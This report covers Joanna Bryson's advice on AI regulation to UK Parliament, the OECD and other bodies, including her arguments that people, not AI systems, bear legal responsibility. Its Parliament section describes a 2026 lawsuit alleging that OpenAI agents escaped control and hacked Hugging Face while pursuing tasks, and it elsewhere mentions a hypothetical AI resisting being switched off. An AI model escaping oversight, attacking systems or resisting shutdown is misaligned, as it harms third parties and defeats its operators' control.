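# Joanna Bryson's advice on AI regulation to the UK Parliament, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the United Nations

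## Bryson's position and how outside experts advise these bodies

Joanna Bryson is a computer scientist and Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School, a private university for public policy in Berlin. Since 2010 she has advised governments and international organisations on how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). She holds that any AI system is an artefact, something people make deliberately, and that the people and companies who make or run it must answer for what it does. She has written or spoken to the UK Parliament, the Council of Europe and the United Nations, among other bodies. She has also advised the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and served as an expert at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

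### Career and the Principles of Robotics

Bryson came to policy from engineering. Her CV of 19 June 2025 lists two degrees in psychology and behavioural science (Chicago 1986, Edinburgh 2000) and two in AI and computer science (Edinburgh 1992, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 2001). She also wrote trading software in Chicago and worked for LEGO on the robot kit that became Mindstorms before joining the computer science department at the University of Bath in October 2002. She left in January 2020 and started at the Hertie School the following month. She became interested in ethics during her doctorate, when she saw how much confusion human-like AI caused. *Joanna Bryson*, a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, dates her first publication on the subject to 1998.

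The first public policy entry in Bryson's CV is a retreat in the New Forest from 29 September to 1 October 2010. Two UK research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, had invited people to discuss robots. In *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*, the law scholar Lilian Edwards (2010) counted about 18 other experts, from robotics, industry, journalism, performance and philosophy. The funders had not asked for a document. According to Bryson (2016) in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, they feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and the academics wanted something to show for their time.

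Fourteen authors put their names to the outcome, the Principles of Robotics, which the EPSRC published online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, reprinted the text with minor corrections. They addressed the rules to people who design, sell and use robots, and rejected the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's famous laws because those give orders to the robot. In paraphrase, the five rules are:

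1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and nobody should use an illusion of feelings or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
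5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group modelled the fifth rule on the UK's register of who was responsible for each car. It noted that, by contrast, nobody had to register as the owner of a dog or cat at the time. The exception in the first rule was a compromise. Bryson recalls that most of those present leaned towards pacifism, but armies already used robots, and the group did not want to open with a principle that everyone knew to be false.

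The official status of the Principles is debatable. The Bruegel profile calls them the first national-level AI ethics policy, but Boden and colleagues themselves described them as a living document meant to inform debate. In 2016 Bryson argued that they did count as policy, since a good part of the affected community had agreed on them and they appeared on government web pages, but she added that she had yet to discover how to get them made into law. They are most firmly established in British Standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots that incorporates the five rules.

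### From artefact to human responsibility

In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson (2019) bases her general argument on the word "artificial", which she says only means that people made the thing, so people are responsible for it by default. She defines intelligence as the capacity to do the right thing at the right time. She leaves sentience and consciousness out of the definition, and complains that manifestos often include them as a way to evade regulation.

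Bryson argues that even when a system learns from data and nobody writes the rules it follows, people choose the learning algorithm and the training data, decide when the system is good enough to release, and decide how to test for that. Developers can document each of these choices, and a regulator can ask to see the documents. An audit, meaning an outside check of whether a system and the company behind it behaved lawfully, can then work much as it does in finance, where auditors look for records showing that people followed proper procedure and do not examine employees' brain cells.

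Makers can therefore answer for AI, but Bryson does not claim that the facts settle whether they must. "Responsibility is not a fact of nature," she writes in the same chapter. She says societies assign it, and should do so in a way that sustains order and lets people flourish. She would leave all of it with people and give none to the machine because, she argues, law works by persuading humans.

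*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) applies this argument to government offices. Officials follow rules partly because they dread losing rank, income or liberty, and nobody can switch that dread off. A programmer can make an AI system respond to rewards and penalties too, but the same programmer, an operator or a hacker can just as easily make it stop responding, or delete the memory on which the penalty depended. Taking a misbehaving program offline may protect people, as swatting a fly does, but Schmitz and Bryson see little value in calling either one an attribution of responsibility. They also set aside the dispute over whether a machine could feel pain, because the law requires a guarantee that penalties will keep working, and digital systems cannot provide one.

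Bryson therefore argues that no AI system should become a legal person, meaning an entity, human or corporate, that can hold rights and duties and be sued in its own name. She made this case in a 2017 article with two law professors, Mihailis Diamantis of Iowa and Tom Grant of Cambridge, after the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots. Bryson (2018) wrote in *How do we hold AI itself accountable* that her co-authors influenced the article far more than she did.

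The three warned that a company could hand its riskiest business to a robot. If the robot harmed someone, the victim could sue it and find that it had no money. When a human is bankrupt, a court still has other sanctions, up to prison. As a precedent, they cited the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to corner the world tin market. The council ran up debts, the price of tin collapsed, and the English courts would not make the member states pay. Courts occasionally hold the people who profit from a company liable for what it owes, but if a robot runs without human direction, there may be nobody to hold liable.

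Corporations are a difficult case for this argument because they are also human inventions and are already legal persons. The 2017 article argued that companies have people behind them who can be held accountable. Bryson (2026) offered a more general test in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, slides for a conference talk. She sorted entities by whether they can know and carry out the law, and by whether they are unique and vulnerable. Most humans and many corporations pass both parts. Shell companies fail the second, and she put "intelligent law systems" in the same category. The test is consistent, but it implies that the law already recognises some persons that it should not.

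### Her position in 2025 and 2026

Bryson's conclusion has not changed since the Principles, though parts of the reasoning have. Boden and colleagues called robots "simply tools". Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, saw a difficulty with this view. If people are responsible and robots are not, every robot that takes over a person's work replaces a responsible agent with a non-responsible machine, and somebody has to analyse the effects.

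Schmitz and Bryson address much the same difficulty, and they give up the view that AI systems are mere tools because a few global suppliers now sell systems that serve many purposes and can call on other digital services with no person in between. They compare AI to the procedures, records and chains of command of an office, which extend what officials can do but hold no responsibility themselves. When people mistake the system for a moral agent, responsibility disappears into what they call an "ethics sink". To avoid this, they ask public bodies to keep clear human lines of accountability, ensure staff can verify that the system works, and leave AI out wherever it would damage the legitimacy or long-term stability of government.

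The verification looks like the weak point. In their example, a person can easily check whether a program has found the disputed passages in two documents. But they also cite research showing that many users, including some bureaucrats, trust AI output indiscriminately.

Bryson's language on legal personality has hardened. The 2017 article advised against it because the drawbacks outweighed the gains, but allowed that very careful planning might yet find ways to hold robots accountable. In a May 2026 post, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) called it impossible to build an artefact that is the peer of a human. She wrote that anything a company can manufacture and copy quickly would become a vehicle for the power of capital if society gave it responsibility. She had already counted the empowerment of governments and corporations among the main threats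 of AI in 2016, but the claim of impossibility is new. It goes further than the paper with Schmitz, which argues that digital systems offer no guarantee and would suit government badly. The post is a short reply to a correspondent and refers readers to longer papers for the argument.

Her talk of 2 October 2025 at GOTO Copenhagen, a conference for software developers, was about what companies should do. Responding to the complaint that AI is too opaque to regulate, the abstract, *AI, Corporate Responsibility, and Democratic Legitimacy*, argues that human institutions are far more complex and function adequately even though no individual understands one completely. In the talk and a later interview, as reported in InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency*, she said that liability should fall on the company as a whole, not on individual programmers.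 She said a firm that builds another supplier's AI into its product needs a contract that lets it recover damages from that supplier, as in the car industry, where customers can sue the manufacturer no matter who made the faulty part. She also said a firm should not deliver a product if it cannot tell whether the system's outputs are acceptable.

She pointed to the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which counts digital products as products. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm caused by what they sell, and the directive gives legal force to something close to the third of the 2011 rules. The similarity is not evidence that the rule led to the directive. The abstract also treats legitimacy as a design requirement for governments as well as AI systems. The reason, given in the paper with Schmitz, is that in a democracy the chain of responsibility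 for an official decision has to end with someone the voters elected.

### The five bodies and the kinds of involvement

The OECD, GPAI and the United Nations address AI mainly through reports or soft law, meaning principles or recommendations that states endorse but no court enforces.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it produces | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Parliament | Members of the Commons and the Lords. Select committees are official; all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) are informal. | Select committees take evidence and report, and the government replies. APPGs may also hold hearings. | No. Only legislation does, and neither kind of group can pass it. |
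| OECD | Governments of mostly wealthy states | AI principles (2019), policy studies | No; the principles are soft law. |
| GPAI | Member governments, and experts whom they nominate | Reports from shared projects | No |
| Council of Europe | European states; it is separate from the European Union | A treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, for which its Ad hoc Committee on AI (CAHAI) prepared the ground | The treaty binds states that ratify it. CAHAI's papers bind nobody. |
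| United Nations | Nearly all the world's states, with agencies such as UNESCO | UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021), reports by advisory bodies | No; the Recommendation is soft law. |

Bryson has also worked on European Union law. She testified to a European Parliament committee in September 2021 and signed a public letter in January 2024 asking Germany not to block the AI Act.

Bryson's CV gives the fullest list of her dealings with all these bodies. It is good evidence that she took part but, because she chose and worded the entries herself, much weaker evidence of what came of it. How much weaker depends on the kind of involvement.

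Written evidence is the easiest kind of advice to assess, because anyone can compare it with the committee's report. In 2017 Bryson wrote five pages for a House of Lords select committee on behalf of her department at Bath. Finding the same points in her evidence and the report proves little, however, if other witnesses also made them. A nominated expert, as Bryson was at GPAI from 2020, contributes directly to the output, but group reports seldom show who contributed what. The Principles of Robotics, which has fourteen authors, raises the same problem.

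A keynote, such as the one she gave to CAHAI in July 2020, puts an argument before the people doing the drafting and shows that the organisers wanted to hear her, but it does not show what the drafters did with the argument. The effect of private consultations is even harder to trace. In August 2024 she met Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, and his team in New York. A conversation like that could influence an official more than any speech, but it leaves no public text to compare with later decisions. Attendance shows only interest and access. For example, she lists herself as an "invited attendee" at the online launch of a publication by the UN's disarmament research institute in June 2022.

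Bryson acknowledges some of these limits in her CV. At a roundtable held by the European Migration Network and the OECD in February 2022, the panel asked whether blockchain was a solution for managing migration. Bryson answered with an unequivocal no, which she notes was left out of the summary document. She also says that one institute, which has named her an affiliated expert since 2023, had not asked her to do anything by January 2025. Counting the CV's entries would not measure her influence either, since she lists a June 2023 panel on repressive uses of AI twice.

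## Evidence to the UK Parliament

Bryson gave her fullest advice to Parliament in written evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which published it on 11 October 2017. The Lords had appointed the committee that June to study the economic, ethical and social effects of AI. According to UK Parliament's *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*, the committee received 207 submissions from companies such as Microsoft and IBM, the governments of Canada and Japan, and many academics.

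### Regulators, encryption and tax

Bryson reprinted her answers in full in *Tomorrow comes today*, a post on a University of Bath blog. She defined AI as any artefact that senses its situation and acts on what it senses. This includes the mechanical governors of the industrial revolution as well as programs that learn from data. She wanted lawmakers to see that earlier advances in computing offer plenty of precedent. A company cannot escape regulation under such a broad definition by arguing that its product is not really AI. But the definition also covers thermostats, so a regulator would need some other way to decide which systems matter.

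She told the Lords that AI and information technology had become important enough to need dedicated regulators, like those for drugs or the environment. Companies would not have to publish their code, she said, since medicine is full of intellectual property and is still well regulated. But she did not want to leave oversight to national governments alone, because many of the problems affect democracy and the party in power may benefit from any irregularity. She therefore recommended that the UK, which had voted the year before to leave the European Union, keep taking part in the EU's work on data and AI. She also referred the committee to 30 pages of recommendations she had written for the OECD.

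Some of her answers went beyond AI law. She called the government's policy on encryption a severe threat to the UK, because she considered back doors a security error in a country that increasingly relies on digital infrastructure. She wanted less inequality, so that people could afford time out of work to find a new place in the economy. She also argued that people who use Google or Facebook are bartering information for a service, and that governments collect no tax on the exchange because no money changes hands. She said governments should either put a price on these exchanges or shift from taxing income to taxing wealth.

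### The audit proposal

The most detailed part of the evidence is a procedure for audits. Citizens or their advocates could trigger one if they suspected that a system used data without authority or was unfairly or unlawfully biased. At first, they would probably have to collect a minimum number of similar complaints. Governments and charities would run automated services to help people find related complaints and any explanations that companies had already given. Bryson hoped that such services could eventually answer each person's query directly.

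The company would then have to show that its decisions carried out lawful duties, were not arbitrary, and did not disadvantage people for a protected characteristic such as sex or race. She listed several possible defences:

- The code is valid.
- The system behaves properly across a relevant range of inputs.
- A particular feature of the person's profile explains the result.
- The data came from a legitimate source.

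In an invented example, a bank's software refuses a loan to a nurse, who suspects that it marks women down for taking time off after having a child. She complains through an advocacy group. One complaint is not enough to start an audit, but the matching service finds 60 similar ones, which is above the threshold, so the audit begins. The bank could open its code to the auditor. It could instead run thousands of test applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and career breaks, and show that the results do not change. Or it could point to two missed credit card payments in the nurse's file. If she had also accused the bank of buying her pharmacy records, it could show that the data came from somewhere else, with her consent.

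An explanation can also work against the company. If the bank explains that the career break caused the refusal, it gives the nurse evidence of discrimination. Under the proposal, the auditor would examine the system's effects and would not need to understand everything inside it. Bryson did not say how high the threshold should be, who would carry out the audit or what would happen to a company that failed it. A threshold protects companies from many weak complaints, but a rare error might never reach it. Many people in the nurse's position would also have no reason to suspect bias, because they see only their own refusals.

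### Product liability and the California lawsuit

In September 2017 Bryson also testified to the APPG on AI, which asked her for a 250-word summary. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights set during training, and a common worry is that nobody can usually say what a single weight means. Bryson argued in the summary that auditors do not need to know, and drew the comparison with financial audits that she repeated in 2019. The bank in the example could run its test applications without knowing what the weights meant.

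She also wanted to keep ordinary product liability for AI. Reducing a company's liability because nobody could predict what its system would do would reward poor engineering, since the company could save money on testing and leave the victims to bear the cost of failures. Ordinary liability gives the company a reason to write clean, maintainable code, which she thought would benefit industry as well.

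The law firm Kemp Little described a legal obstacle in evidence quoted in the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018). Courts often limit liability to outcomes that someone could have foreseen, and it can be hard to work out how an AI system reached a decision. A reply based on Bryson's argument would be that the company chose to release a system that nobody can predict.

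A court in San Francisco may soon have to decide a similar question. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. That July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, the company tested models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

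OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta's reasoning is close to Bryson's. "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple," he told reporters, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). He argues that people should not build or test things that can hurt others without proper safeguards. His legal grounds, however, are unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI was testing these models and had not sold them, so rules about defective goods would be hard to apply.

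Florida's suit of June 2026 is a closer test of her argument. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported that the suit treats ChatGPT as a defective product under product liability law and names the chief executive, Sam Altman. If both states win, they will have shown that ordinary law can be enforced against AI companies, but California will have needed more of that law than the product liability Bryson recommended.

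The California case is also relevant to audits. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, an auditor who relied on a company's cooperation would learn little.

### The 2018 hearing with Nick Bostrom

On 19 July 2018 Bryson spoke at a meeting in the House of Commons on how to make AI safe for humans. The All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations held it jointly with the APPG on AI. The other speakers were Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had worked in the Obama White House; Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*; and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence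 Risks* gives the year as 2017, which must be a mistake. Bryson's blog and CV both give 2018, and CSER gives the day as Thursday 19 July, which fits 2018 but not 2017.

In her talk, which she later posted online, Bryson argued that intelligence is a form of computation and that computation takes time, energy and space. A system has to search through possible plans to find the right thing to do, and the number of plans is the number of options raised to the power of the number of steps. With 100 possible actions, there are 100², or 10,000, two-step plans and 100¹⁰, or a hundred billion billion, ten-step plans. She said there are more possible 35-move games of chess than atoms in the universe. Using many processors at once can save time, but it doesn't save energy and needs more space.

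Bryson concluded that "omniscience is not a real threat." No single algorithm can solve all of AI, so she expected a continuing arms race rather than a race to one discovery. She had used the same reasoning in her Lords evidence to dismiss the fear that one country, company or machine would suddenly know everything and dominate the world.

Bostrom spoke next. According to CSER, he saw a real chance that a superior general AI would emerge within a few decades, and pointed to deep learning, which lets programs learn from raw data without people breaking each problem into parts. He wanted policymakers to work on controlling such systems, avoiding an international race, and considering whether digital minds might deserve moral concern.

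According to Bryson's blog, Bostrom said that AI was improving exponentially and that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, showed AI could overcome the explosion of possibilities she had described. She had no later slot to answer him, so she wrote her reply under the text of her talk. She wrote that Felten and the researcher Miles Brundage had shown graphs in which Go programs improved in a straight line, so people could have predicted to within a few months when the programs would overtake humans. She added that people designed chess and Go to be fun, and that the same techniques might fail in search spaces nobody had designed that way. She also repeated Felten's point that nobody was going to put every ability into one system and give it the motives of an ape.

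Bostrom's argument does not depend on a system that can search everything, which Bryson rightly says is impossible. A dangerous system only has to outperform people, who cannot search every game of chess either. AlphaGo won after examining a tiny fraction of the possible games of Go. Steady progress still passes the human level, though it is easier to predict than exponential progress.

Her doubt about games was reasonable in 2018 but has not held up. Boone reported that OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw in the attack on Hugging Face, and computer networks, unlike games, are not designed to be fun. The agents were not omniscient, and Bonta's complaint attributes the models' destructive behaviour to their efforts to complete assigned tasks, which does not require animal motives, but the agents still escaped their operator's control. Felten's warning at the same hearing,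 that people would lose control by building systems too complex for them to understand or secure, has held up better.

Bryson told the Lords that AI was "already super-human in many domains", and at the 2018 hearing she went further, saying that it already exceeded natural intelligence in every regard. In 2023 she spoke at the Cambridge Union for the motion that AI is an existential threat. The motion alone does not show what she argued, but in 2018 she had used "existential threats" for political dangers such as the break-up of the EU and NATO.

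The APPG's page on the hearing also attributes to her an argument about product liability, but in the posted text of her talk she mentions human accountability and then says she will not speak about it further. The page's passage is nearly identical to her 250-word summary from 2017, so whoever compiled the page probably copied it from there. This is a small but clear sign of influence, since somebody at the APPG knew her earlier advice and thought it worth repeating.

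### The 2021 hearing on robot rights

The same two groups invited Bryson back on 13 December 2021 to discuss the rights of robots. The other speakers were David Gunkel, an American scholar who takes the idea of robot rights seriously, and Jacob Turner, a barrister who wrote *Robot Rules*. In her notes for the session, *Why AI is amoral, and artefacts can’t consent*, Bryson wrote that she normally declines events about "robot rights", a phrase she finds abhorrent, but would comply with any invitation from her country's parliament.

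Because societies assign responsibility, Bryson said, Parliament should ask which choice is compatible with a stable system of justice. Her case did not depend on whether AI is conscious or opaque. Most AI systems are commercial products, and giving them legal personality would let their owners create perfect "shell companies". She asked Parliament not to let powerful organisations limit their legal or tax liabilities by automating part of a business or by hiding who developed and ran a product. She also said that software is still a product even if a company uses it to provide a service.

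Turner made the opposite case that week in a newspaper article, *Animals have legal rights, so why not AI?* He argued that AI is the first technology that makes decisions for itself, while existing law governs only human decisions, which leaves gaps when AI causes harm or creates something valuable. Requiring a person to approve every decision would add errors and delay, he wrote, like the old rule that a man with a red flag had to walk in front of every car. He proposed giving AI a status like that of a company, with some rights but not others, and with human owners and directors. People could misuse this status to avoid blame, but they can misuse companies too, and the law holds the humans behind a company responsible in exceptional cases.

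The word "exceptional" weakens Turner's argument, because it means the owners would be protected most of the time, which is what worries Bryson. If an AI has human owners and directors, a victim can often sue them or their company even if the AI has no legal status. Bryson reports that speakers at another APPG session, in January 2022, apparently agreed that AI-created work raised no need for legal personality, because the firm that owns the AI already has it. Turner's argument is stronger where an AI causes harm and no human was at fault. Even then, legal personality would help the victim only if the law also required the AI to hold money or insurance.

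Bryson's notes are not a reliable guide to what Gunkel said, because she later added that she had guessed wrongly what the other speakers would argue. She had expected someone to argue that people identify with AI, and that if they deny it moral standing they will treat others worse too. She replied that nobody demands rights for web search or factory robots, and that if people could not help identifying with some machine, society could ban it or protect it like a work of art.

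### What Parliament and the lawyers did

The Lords committee reported in April 2018 and rejected the kind of regulator Bryson wanted. It considered blanket AI regulation inappropriate at that stage and preferred to rely on existing sector regulators. It did ask the government to encourage new ways of auditing the datasets used in AI, a narrower measure than letting citizens trigger an audit of a whole system.

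Neither the committee nor its witnesses could tell whether existing law on liability was enough. The committee asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, to look into this as soon as possible. Bryson had been more definite, advising that the ordinary rules be kept. The committee's discussion of liability and legal personality does not cite her. The list of witnesses does not name her either, though it includes the Bath computer science department, for which she wrote. The point closest to hers came from Chris Reed, a law professor, who told the committee, "you never apply law to technology; you always apply law to humans". Similar wording in a later policy could therefore have come from him as easily as from her.

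The Law Commission published *AI and the Law* (2025) seven years later, as a discussion paper with no proposals for reform. It ended with what the commissioners called a "potentially radical option", granting AI systems some form of legal personality. They thought AI was not yet advanced enough to justify this but might be "in the near future", as the New Law Journal reported. The law would then need ways to identify each system and to punish any that committed a crime, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. Bryson considers such punishment impossible to guarantee, for the reasons she gave with Schmitz. The commissioners moved away from her position by keeping the option open.

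The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, another group of lawyers, backed by the Ministry of Justice, has stayed closer to Bryson's view. It started from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law, so responsibility for harm must fall on people or organisations, as Bristows' *Can AI be sued* explained when the taskforce published its draft. In its final statement, the taskforce concluded that judges can adapt existing law to deal with harm from AI, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. This supports Bryson's view that the ordinary rules are adequate, but the statement does not bind the courts. The taskforce was also describing the law as it stands, so its agreement with her is not evidence that she influenced it.

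There is no known record of Bryson giving evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry after 2023. An obvious opportunity was the Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into AI, which held hearings in 2025, including one session on liability and accountability.

Parliament had not passed a general AI law by December 2026. In a Lords debate that June (Hansard, 2026), Lord Holmes of Richmond called for a bill covering every sector "now". Holmes had sat on the committee that advised against blanket regulation in 2018.

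## Work for the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The 30 pages of recommendations that Bryson mentioned to the Lords came out of work for the OECD that had begun the year before. Every two years the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy picks an issue for policymakers to look at, and in 2016 it picked AI. It invited Bryson to speak at a half-day forum in Paris on 17 November.

### The 2016 forum

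Bryson lists her talk at the OECD forum as "Artificial Intelligence versus Legal Persons". According to the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017), which the speakers reviewed, she recommended the five Principles of Robotics and argued against legal personality for robots. She said that AI's place in society is a choice about values, and that scientists cannot discover the answer for everyone else.

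She also doubted that AI would cause unemployment. She thought AI reduces the differences between workers, so employers can hire less skilled people. She also argued that people who earn money spend it, which creates work for others. She expected redistribution to be the largest problem. People around the world supply technology companies with information, which in her view makes them something like employees, but the companies pay tax in one country at most.

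OECD staff began the summary with the main points of the discussion and attributed them to participants in general, but several are recognisably Bryson's. Participants defined AI by the ability to "do the right thing at the right time", and some pointed out that the vast number of possible actions and the architecture designers choose limit any AI system. Among the individual presentations, only Bryson's contains these points. The staff also recorded the view that AI "cannot usefully be made a legal person". Her talk clearly affected how the OECD described the meeting, though the summary is a record of the discussion and not a policy.

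Several participants asked the OECD to write general guidelines for AI. Anne Carblanc, who led its work on the digital economy, closed the forum by outlining a timetable of analysis and a larger meeting in 2017, then perhaps a formal recommendation to governments in 2018.

### The 2017 paper and conference

Karine Perset, the forum's contact at the OECD, commissioned the paper. Bryson delivered it in May 2017 as "Current and Potential Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems on Society". That October she gave a talk with the same title in a session on transparency, oversight and ethics at "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", a two-day OECD conference in Paris.

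More than 40 people spoke at the conference, according to CSISAC (2017), the council that represents civil society at the OECD. The OECD's *AI*, a summary of the event, lists algorithmic discrimination, privacy and liability among the main concerns, but with so many speakers, these cannot be traced to Bryson. In December the OECD organised a session of the same name at the Internet Governance Forum in Geneva, where Bryson spoke on its behalf, according to her CV.

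With the OECD's permission, Bryson (2019) reworked some of the material she had given it into a book chapter, *The past decade and future of AI's Impact on Society*. The chapter cites events from 2018, so it is not exactly what the OECD received, but it gives her recommendations and the reasons for them.

Much of this work is about inequality. Bryson suspects that some technologies remove costs that used to protect small businesses. Suppose a local baker sells a loaf for £3, and a distant factory sells one for £2 plus £1.50 for delivery. The baker keeps the customers until delivery costs less than £1, and then the factory takes them all. Railways, oil and the telegraph may have had this effect in the late nineteenth century, and AI and the internet may be having it now. She presents this as ongoing research and says that experts disagree on the causes.

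Her remedy is the wealth tax that she also suggested to the Lords, which could fall on a company's market value. She would distribute the revenue between countries in proportion to the amount and value of the data that companies take from each. A large market such as the EU could demand this as a condition of access to its citizens. She concedes that the scheme would take substantial innovation, since no world government exists to collect the money. She also notes, without connecting it to the tax, that companies often collect data on speculation and may not find a valuable use for it for years. Until they do, governments would struggle to divide revenue by the data's value.

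Bryson rejects a tax on robots, which Bill Gates had supported, because AI does not come in units. There is no equivalent of horsepower for measuring how many people an algorithm replaces, and developers could redesign a system to reduce whatever a tax authority counted.

To help workers, she recommends higher minimum wages and the flexible policy that Germany used in the recession, when companies could put staff on shorter hours and the state made up part of their pay. This gave people time to retrain and let companies keep experienced employees. She opposes a universal basic income for three reasons:

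- Many supporters hope to fund it by cutting public services, which more people will need as life becomes more complicated.
- People would soon take it for granted, as they do rubbish collection.
- She would rather have money circulate through local jobs, because neighbours depend on each other for things like clean water and fire protection.

The second reason is weak. People do take rubbish collection for granted, but that is no argument against collecting rubbish.

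Bryson is sympathetic to the idea that personal data is part of a person rather than an asset. A company could then use it only under a lease or contract, and could not sell it on without consent. Because individuals would struggle to prove that someone had accessed their data, she thinks governments are best placed to defend them, probably through class-action lawsuits. She also warns that governments can use the same data against their own citizens, and cites China's detention of more than a million Muslims. She hopes that well-governed countries will attract people who value liberty and become strong enough to protect others, but this does not guarantee protection for people who cannot leave.

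### Liability, standards and public opinion

The chapter also sets out a rule for liability. If somebody misuses an AI system, the owner is at fault. If the system causes harm in proper use, the manufacturer is probably liable unless it can prove both due diligence and exceptional circumstances. This is a little more lenient than strict product liability, under which a victim can recover damages even from a careful manufacturer.

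Bryson argues that parliaments deliberately make law slowly so that businesses and families can plan, and that legislation alone cannot keep up with AI. She had earlier proposed that experts write standards through their professional organisations while governments monitor the work and enforce the results. In the chapter she goes further, saying that legislation need not change at all, because if courts and regulators hold companies to account in the ordinary way, the companies will have to develop new ways of proving due diligence as fast as they develop new products. This is hard to reconcile with the dedicated regulator she recommended to the Lords in 2017, since Parliament would normally have to legislate to create one.

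She criticises "value alignment" as populist, describing it as the idea that society should lead and approve the direction of science and technology. She writes that asking the public what it wants from AI is like asking which science fiction film people would most like to see come true. She would have the public set priorities through elected governments and leave the details to expert negotiators. AI researchers usually use the term to mean making a system's goals match what people want, and her objection does not apply to that work.

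Bryson takes superintelligence more seriously than her 2018 speech in Parliament suggests. She accepts that systems which learn how to learn can grow exponentially, but says that human culture has done so since the invention of writing, with hazardous results such as global warming. She finds it ludicrous that a chess robot might learn to shoot people who switch it off, since nobody has built a chess program that knows about anything beyond the board or can fire a gun. This argument works for chess programs but is much weaker for systems like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, whose general skill with software gave them a far wider range of actions.

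### Comparison with the OECD AI Principles

OECD members adopted the AI Principles in May 2019. By 2021, 46 countries had adhered to them and the G20 had based its own principles on them, according to the OECD (2022). The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. The principles and recommendations compare with Bryson's chapter as follows.

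| Subject | Bryson's chapter | OECD AI Principles | How close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Owners and manufacturers answer for AI; the system never does. | The organisations and people who develop, deploy or operate AI are accountable, according to their roles. | Very close, but the OECD sets no liability rule |
| Transparency | Decisions should be traceable and explainable, though nobody need account for every weight in a neural network. | People should be able to understand outcomes and challenge those that harm them. | Close |
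| Safety | Engineers should build safety into the architecture, and the law can require it. | Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life. | Close |
| Privacy | Strong encryption without back doors; governments sue over the worst violations. | Respect for privacy and data protection | Same aim, but without her methods |
| Work | Shorter hours with state support, higher minimum wages, less inequality | Training, support for displaced workers, dialogue with employers and unions | Partial |
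| Tax | Tax wealth and share the revenue between countries. | Reducing inequality is an aim, but there is no tax proposal. | Far apart |
| Law | Enforce existing law and let professional bodies write standards. | Review and adapt regulation, and develop standards by consensus. | Partial |
| Research | More money for the humanities and social sciences | Investment in AI research, including its social, legal and ethical effects | Partial |

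The OECD agreed most with Bryson on the general duties of people who make and use AI. It left out nearly all her specific mechanisms, above all the international tax, which would have been much harder for dozens of governments to endorse.

The similarity does not prove Bryson's influence, and there is an obvious alternative source. At the 2016 forum, six months before Bryson delivered her paper, the Japanese law and policy scholar Susumu Hirano presented eight draft principles modelled on the OECD's privacy guidelines. They included transparency, security, safety, privacy and accountability, which cover every row of the table where the agreement is close. IP-Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (2018) reported that Japan's vice-minister Masahiko Tominaga later called for international discussion of risks such as opacity and loss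 of control at the Geneva session.

Bryson did not sit on the expert group that prepared the Principles, and she is not on the OECD's list of its 55 members and other people who helped. The list includes Hirano, and also Konstantinos Karachalios of the engineers' association IEEE, who spoke in the same session as Bryson at the 2017 conference. The group's chair, Wonki Min of South Korea, had moderated the Geneva session, according to Digital Watch's *AI* (2017), so he had probably heard Bryson speak.

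There is better evidence that she contributed to the OECD's background research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, a book-length OECD report from 2019, Perset, Nishigata and Aranda thank her by name, separately from the expert group. One of the report's reference lists includes four presentations by other speakers at the 2017 conference but not her paper. It does include *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that she wrote with 25 other people.

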